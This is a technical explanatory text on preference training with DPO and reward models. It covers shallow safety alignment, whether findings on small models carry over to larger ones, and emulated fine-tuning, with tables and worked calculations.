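*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in released Gemma and Llama 2 chat models mostly affects the opening of a response. The training of those models was not limited to DPO. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary preference data. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length, then trained on the shortened pairs. An explicit reward model based on gemma-2b-it and trained on Skywork data scored as follows on RewardBench.

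| Share of each response kept | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9 |
| 50% | 75.9 |
| 40% | 76.4 |
| 25% | 69.9 |

They report that DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also worked about as well or better when it used half or less of each response instead of the whole response. When they compared the DPO-trained model with its reference token by token, the two differed most near the start of a response.

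The training results only weakly support the word "shallow". The first 40% of a response is much more than its opening words, and keeping only the first quarter lowered the score by 6 points. Cutting every response by the same fraction also keeps the longer response in each pair longer, so a model could still learn from length.

The token-by-token comparison is closer to the original claim, but it has an ordinary explanation. Once a response to the kettle question begins by recommending citric acid, the trained model and its reference will probably continue in much the same way. DPO can therefore change an entire answer by changing how it begins. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument formally for refusals. If the later tokens of a response are already predictable from the earlier ones, they contribute little to the DPO gradient, and training mostly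 changes the opening. A model trained this way may have learned little about what to do once a harmful answer has begun.

How far into a response the effect reaches depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the pairs in a planned order. For 200 unsafe responses, it measured how strongly each model suppressed the token at each position. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the planned order. Even standard DPO therefore had some effect well beyond the opening words. With the planned order, suppression over the whole response also grew about threefold, so the effect became stronger everywhere rather than moving towards the later tokens, although the paper calls this deeper alignment.

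## Judging whether a small-scale result holds in larger models

Most of the experiments described so far used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer applying these results to a larger model may be relying on one or more of their findings about which dataset is best, which training objective is best, which settings work, how large the gain is, and what the model learns to prefer. Some of these findings can hold at the larger size even if others don't. A dataset might be the best choice at every size but add four points at 1 billion parameters and almost nothing at 70 billion.

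### How much size adds to ranking accuracy

Bai and colleagues trained explicit reward models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. On the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, their ranking accuracy roughly followed this formula, with $P$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

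The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Going from 1 to 50 billion parameters adds 2.7 points with natural logarithms and only 1.2 with base 10. The paper probably uses natural logarithms, because elsewhere it gives log 64 as about 4.2.

| Parameters | Pairs | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80,000 | 68.8% |
| 50 billion | 80,000 | 71.5% |
| 1 billion | 500,000 | 71.5% |

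Doubling the number of pairs adds about 1 point, and doubling the number of parameters adds about half a point. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore need about six times as many pairs to match one with 50 billion. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the helpfulness data used for the fit had fewer than 100,000 pairs.

A gain of 2.7 points is small for a 50-fold increase in size, probably in part because noisy labels limit how accurate any model can be on this data. This suggests that a small reward model is a reasonable substitute for a large one if only ranking accuracy matters. But models that are 68.8% and 71.5% accurate could still disagree on almost 60% of pairs, if they never made mistakes on the same pairs. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust when a language model was trained against them, an advantage the accuracy formula doesn't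 capture.

The formula didn't work for a dataset of summary comparisons. Accuracy on that dataset changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so extrapolating from the smallest models would have predicted the accuracy of the largest poorly. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. If so, a reward model may need to be about as capable as the model that wrote the responses to judge them well, which would be a problem for experiments that train a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs written by much stronger ones.

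### Newer reward models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs, which they had selected from 40 million public ones. The table shows the models' average scores on seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Parameters | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 | – |
| 1 billion | – | 72.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 | – |
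| 3 billion | – | 77.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 | – |
| 8 billion | 79.3 | 85.8 |

Scores rise with size in both families, but two small models are a poor basis for predicting a larger one. A straight line fitted to score against the logarithm of size, using the two smallest models in each family, predicts 81.6 for Qwen at 8 billion parameters (2.3 points too high) and 81.4 for Llama (4.4 points too low). The 8-billion-parameter Llama model comes from an earlier release than the two smaller ones, so size isn't the only difference between them.

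The average also hides large differences between skills. RM-Bench has an easy setting, where the better response also has the more attractive style, and a hard one, where the worse response does. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 8-billion one, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.9% in the easy setting and from 54.8% to 70.1% in the hard one. A developer who tested only on easy pairs could conclude that size makes little difference.

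Training data can matter more than model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 75.2, while the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, averages 73.8. The larger model still scores higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore shows little about the effect of size unless both were trained on the same pairs.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of model sizes. They built 15 million preference pairs from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used them to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as explicit reward models. They measured how the loss on three kinds of test changed during training.

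| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting well-written responses with planted flaws | improves | improves | improves |
| Picking the correct answer (six tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions) | improves on none | improves slightly on some, gets worse on others | improves on all six |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

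In Wang and colleagues' experiments, forum votes taught the 72-billion-parameter model to recognise correct code, but not the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. If they had trained only the smallest model, they could have wrongly concluded that forum votes don't teach this skill. The smallest model did get better at spotting planted flaws, and that result held in larger models. A small model's failure is thus weaker evidence about large models than its success, at least for skills the small model may lack altogether.

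The differences between the three models may not be due to size alone. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all three, and these settings may have suited one model better than the others.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on people's preferences partly to style. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the human and GPT-4 labels still favoured long, heavily formatted responses. Once the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but neither improved with more training.

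The two papers seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over their first small dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues saw gains across 15 million forum votes. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues report an average over benchmarks, which mixes skills that improve with skills that don't. The data sources also differ, since language models labelled much of the public data Liu and colleagues collected. Either way, the 0.015 in the 2022 formula describes one dataset and shouldn't be applied to others.

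### Whether the best dataset stays the best

All of these results concern explicit reward models. For DPO, the best evidence on datasets comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who trained eight SFT checkpoints on each of five public datasets. The table gives average scores over their 14 benchmarks for these datasets and for UltraMix, the mixture they selected from the five. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how closely the ranking of the five original datasets for each model matches the ranking for Llama 3.1 8B.

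| Model | SFT | Tulu 3 mix | orpo-dpo-mix-40k | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code-Preference-Pairs | UltraMix | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 | 56.04 | – |
| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 46.66 | 46.45 | 45.38 | 45.06 | 49.60 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 | 62.05 | 0.9 |
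| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 47.08 | 47.26 | 45.78 | 46.51 | 50.02 | 0.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 45.69 | 49.55 | 46.51 | 45.92 | 52.04 | 0.4 |
| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 43.69 | 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.72 | 46.88 | 0.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 34.05 | 35.13 | 33.66 | 32.63 | 36.57 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 35.68 | 36.56 | 34.99 | 35.30 | 38.74 | 0.8 |

The Tulu 3 mix is the best of the five original datasets for every model, so a developer who had tested them only on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model would have chosen the best one for all the others. The second-best dataset is orpo-dpo-mix-40k for three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but UltraFeedback for OLMo 2 7B and all four smaller models.

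The correlation in the last column is Spearman's. With $n$ datasets and $d$ for the difference between a dataset's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For SmolLM3, the calculation is as follows.

| Dataset | Rank with Llama 8B | Rank with SmolLM3 | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| orpo-dpo-mix-40k | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| UltraFeedback | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
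| Code-Preference-Pairs | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. It would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

With only five datasets, these figures are very uncertain. Of the 120 ways to order five datasets, 8 have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given order, so unrelated rankings would reach that level 7% of the time. Tiny differences in score can also change the correlation a lot. If Instella's score with orpo-dpo-mix-40k had been 0.26 points higher, its correlation with Llama would have been 0.9 instead of 0.4, and a different random seed could easily change a score by that much.

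Comparing datasets in pairs is more informative. Four small models and ten pairs of datasets give 40 comparisons. When a small model's scores on a pair differ by at least 1 point, the higher-scoring dataset is also better for Llama 8B in 23 of 26 cases. When they differ by less, this is true in 8 of 14 cases, which is close to chance. The comparisons aren't independent, because the Tulu mix wins so many of them, but a gap of less than a point in a single small run is clearly not enough to choose between datasets.

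All three disagreements with larger gaps concern UltraFeedback and orpo-dpo-mix-40k. The four small models score 0.9 to 3.9 points higher with UltraFeedback, while the four larger ones score within 0.7 points of each other on the two datasets, with neither consistently ahead. This looks like a real effect of size. One possible cause is that orpo-dpo-mix-40k has a large share of mathematics, which a small model may be too weak to benefit from. With Llama 8B, most of orpo-dpo-mix-40k's lead over UltraFeedback comes from mathematics, code, reasoning and TruthfulQA. But this wouldn't explain why SmolLM3 scored almost a point below its SFT checkpoint after training on orpo-dpo-mix-40k.

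Size may also matter less than model family. The five datasets rank in the same order on OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B, while the rankings on OLMo 2 7B and Llama 8B correlate at only 0.8, even though those two models are close in size. One matching pair isn't much evidence, but it suggests testing on a small model from the same family as the target.

The Tulu mix may have done best at every model size because it is the largest dataset, rather than because it has the best pairs. It has over 25 times as many prompts as HelpSteer2, and Djuhera and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so models trained on it took far more training steps. Training on equal-sized samples from all five datasets would separate the two explanations.

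Wang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained explicit reward models on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (800,000), and tested them on 18 parts of reward-model benchmarks. Models trained on the RLHFlow data scored highest at both sizes on 12 of the 18, but the order of the other two datasets reversed between sizes on 8. On RewardBench's reasoning section, UltraFeedback led HelpSteer2 by 4.3 points at 7 billion parameters and trailed it by 0.4 at 72 billion, where both scored over 96%.

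### Objectives and settings

It is harder to judge whether the best objective for small models is also the best for larger ones, because the settings need to change with both the objective and the model size. For example, Najafi and Fyshe found DPO clearly better only at 8 billion parameters, but that may reflect the very different learning rates they used rather than model size.

Cai and colleagues' programming experiments on four sizes of one model family give a cleaner example. DPO beat SFT at every size when the preference pairs used smaller models' failed programs. With the student model's own failed programs, DPO was worse than SFT at 7 billion parameters and level with it at 72 billion.

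Differences between objectives can also be too slight for a small experiment to detect. Liu and colleagues compared published reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The one trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss averaged 71.2 over seven benchmarks, higher than every model with a modified loss. One of the modified-loss models averaged 71.0 but beat it on RewardBench, by 95.0 to 94.3. Liu and colleagues caution that the finding applies only to this series of models. Still, it suggests that a developer with limited compute should compare datasets before comparing losses.

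Some training settings matter less as models grow. HH-RLHF has more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, so Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. They saw the same pattern when they varied the proportions of the two kinds of comparison. A small model may therefore show a strong conflict between two goals that a larger model can learn together.

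Other settings need retuning at each size. In the Pythia experiments on over-optimisation, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones with the same beta, so a beta chosen for it would probably keep a larger model too close to its reference. Liu and colleagues also changed the learning rate with model size in their early experiments. Batch size mattered less. Increasing it from 256 to 10,240 pairs left their final scores unchanged and reduced compute by about 35%.

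The method for choosing settings carries over to larger models more easily than the settings themselves. If evaluating checkpoints from the first epoch identifies the best beta for a small model, the same procedure should work for a large one, even if the best beta is different.

### The size and direction of a gain

Djuhera and colleagues' table shows no simple relation between model size and the gain from DPO. The Tulu mix added 4.3 points to OLMo 2 1B, 1.3 to SmolLM2 1.7B, 4.3 to SmolLM3 3B and 3.9 to Llama 8B. The two smallest models had the largest and the smallest gain of all eight, so something other than size must strongly affect the result. One candidate is how much each model had already learned during SFT.

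UltraMix leads the Tulu mix by 1.7 to 2.5 points for the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 1.1 to 1.3 points for the four smaller ones. Larger models may benefit more from careful data selection. But Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mixture after looking at results for Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, which could have favoured models of that size.

The first version of UltraMix, with 170,000 pairs, beat the Tulu mix on six of the eight models but fell behind it by 0.5 points on SmolLM2 and by 0.3 on SmolLM3. If the researchers had tested only those two models, they might have abandoned the approach.

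The same training can even help models of one size and harm those of another. Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered small models' scores on a wide range of language tests, a drop they call an alignment tax. But it raised the scores of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. They warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

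Even OLMo 2 1B gained from DPO on all five datasets, so small models evidently don't always show an alignment tax. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Bai and colleagues measured the change from a pretrained model after reinforcement learning, while Djuhera and colleagues measured the change from an SFT checkpoint after DPO. Some of the tax could arise during SFT, which Djuhera and colleagues' comparison would miss.

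*WorldPM* reports a more recent reversal. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, starting from either an ordinary Qwen model or one already trained on the 15 million forum pairs. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent.

| Test | 7B, ordinary start | 7B, forum start | 72B, ordinary start | 72B, forum start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
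| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 57.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 88.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.3 |

Starting from the forum-trained model lowered instruction-following accuracy by 1.5 points at 7 billion parameters but raised it by 4.4 points at 72 billion. The gain in mathematics was 12 times as large for the larger model. On the reasoning test, the larger model gained less because it was already close to the maximum score. A small gain in a large model can therefore mean either that the method has stopped working or that the test has become too easy.

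### Applying a small model's changes to a larger one

The comparisons above retrain models at each size. A more direct test of whether a learned preference transfers is to apply what a small model learned to a large one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, called emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. The method needs a small model before and after fine-tuning, and a large model that has had no fine-tuning.

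For each possible next token, the method measures how much fine-tuning changed the small model's log-probability, and adds that change to the large model's log-probability:

$$\log \tilde\pi(y_t) = \log \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{ref}}(y_t) + \log \frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} - \log Z$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token after the prompt and the response so far, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The middle term, summed over a whole response, is the small model's implicit reward divided by beta. The formula therefore approximates the solution of the DPO objective with the small model's reward and the large model as the reference. It is not exact because it rescales the probabilities at each token instead of over all possible responses. It requires both models to use the same tokens.

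This example adapts one from Mitchell and colleagues and uses invented numbers. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and there are only three possible next tokens.

| Token | Small, before | Small, after | After ÷ before | Large, before | Product | Emulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 45% | 0.675 | 83% |
| Beijing | 30% | 51% | 1.7 | 5% | 0.085 | 10% |
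| 1955 | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 | 6% |

After fine-tuning, the small model answers a "where" question with a place, but it gives Beijing a slightly higher probability than Paris. The large model, which hasn't been fine-tuned, gives Paris a higher probability than Beijing, but its most probable answer is the year. Fine-tuning changed the small model's probability for each token by some ratio, and multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios favours Paris, the correct answer, even though it wasn't the most probable token for either model alone.

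Mitchell and colleagues tested this with pairs of models from three families: Llama (7 and 65 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion). GPT-4 rated the responses to 256 prompts from HH-RLHF and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On average, adding the changes from fine-tuning a small model to a large base model produced nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that the large fine-tuned model had over the small one, but improved helpfulness less. Applying a large model's changes to a small base model improved helpfulness more than factual accuracy.

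The helpfulness result suggests that large models learn something in fine-tuning that small ones don't. If both learned the same changes, adding the small model's changes to the large base model should have come close to the large fine-tuned model in helpfulness too.

Most of these results come from models fine-tuned with SFT or reinforcement learning, not DPO. In one experiment, however, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one copy of Llama 2 7B on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and another on the harmlessness half, then combined the two implicit rewards in varying proportions. Applying the combinations to the 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harm than applying them to the 7-billion-parameter one, so what the small models learned through DPO was useful in a model ten times as large. The experiment didn't include a 70-billion-parameter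 model trained with DPO on the same pairs, so it doesn't show how much was lost by training the smaller models instead.

The ratings are also uncertain. On 100 responses, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the human annotators may be less accurate than GPT-4.

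The method can fail when the small base model gives a token almost no probability, because a tiny absolute change then produces a huge ratio. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the adjustment for improbable tokens, and factual errors per prompt fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, with the mildest cut-off. Generating each token also requires running the large model once and the small one twice. Letting the small fine-tuned model propose several tokens at a time for the large one to check made generation about 2.5 times as fast.

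*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the large model to reproduce the small model's changes, so that the small model is no longer needed afterwards. For each response $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

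The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much the large model should change. Suppose DPO raised the small model's log-probability for one response by 2 and lowered it for another by 5. With $\gamma$ at 1, the loss is lowest when the large model's log-probabilities change by the same amounts. Halving $\gamma$ to 0.5 doubles these target changes to +4 and −10.

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) points out that, in emulated fine-tuning, the large model can have a different architecture from the small one. A developer could therefore apply one set of learned changes to several base models and see where they help.

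These methods also transfer a small model's mistakes. If the small model learned to prefer long responses, the emulated model will prefer them too, and a large model trained to match the small one will reproduce any likelihood displacement. Small models seem to rely on length more than large ones do. In *WorldPM*, the models' preferences depended less on length as model size and training data increased. Early in training, they ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and only 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second kept rising. A small experiment may therefore exaggerate how strongly a dataset teaches a model to write at length.

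### Checks before relying on a small result

The most useful check is to repeat the experiment at another size in the same model family. OLMo 2 is convenient because it has public SFT checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to size, training the larger one on the Tulu mix would take about 20 processor-hours, compared with 3 for the smaller one. The experimenter should choose the learning rate and beta separately at each size, and keep the pairs, their order and the number of training steps the same. Two sizes are enough to reveal a reversal, but a third is needed to see whether a gain shrinks as models grow.

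The size of difference a developer can trust depends on how much scores vary between random seeds. In Djuhera and colleagues' results, gaps of at least a point usually carried over to Llama 8B, while smaller ones often didn't. A developer who finds a half-point gap between two datasets should run more seeds or treat them as equal. It's also safer to use the small model to rule out the worst datasets than to pick a single winner, for example by taking the best two or three of five to the larger model.

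When a method fails on a small model, the developer should check whether the model can do the task. If the model solves only 2% of the mathematics problems, failing to teach it a preference for correct solutions is weak evidence that the method would fail on a model that solves 60%. When a method succeeds, the main risk is that the small model learned something superficial, such as a preference for longer responses. Comparing the gain on pairs where the better response is longer with the gain on pairs where it is shorter would help to detect this.

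If the small and large models share a vocabulary, a developer can use emulated fine-tuning to preview the large model's results with little compute before any large training run. The developer applies the small model's fine-tuning changes to the large base model, generates a few hundred responses and has a judge compare them with the small fine-tuned model's responses. If the large model's responses aren't better, either the learned change doesn't transfer or the method's approximation has failed, so DPO might still work on the large model itself.

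None of these checks can establish that a result applies to the leading closed models. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most developers of these models don't disclose the preference pairs they train on. Outsiders therefore can't repeat that training on a small model or find out whether an open dataset resembles the private ones. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers should routinely share such data, and their helpfulness comparisons remain available. But those comparisons came from models that are now more than four years old, so they reveal little about what Anthropic trains on today.
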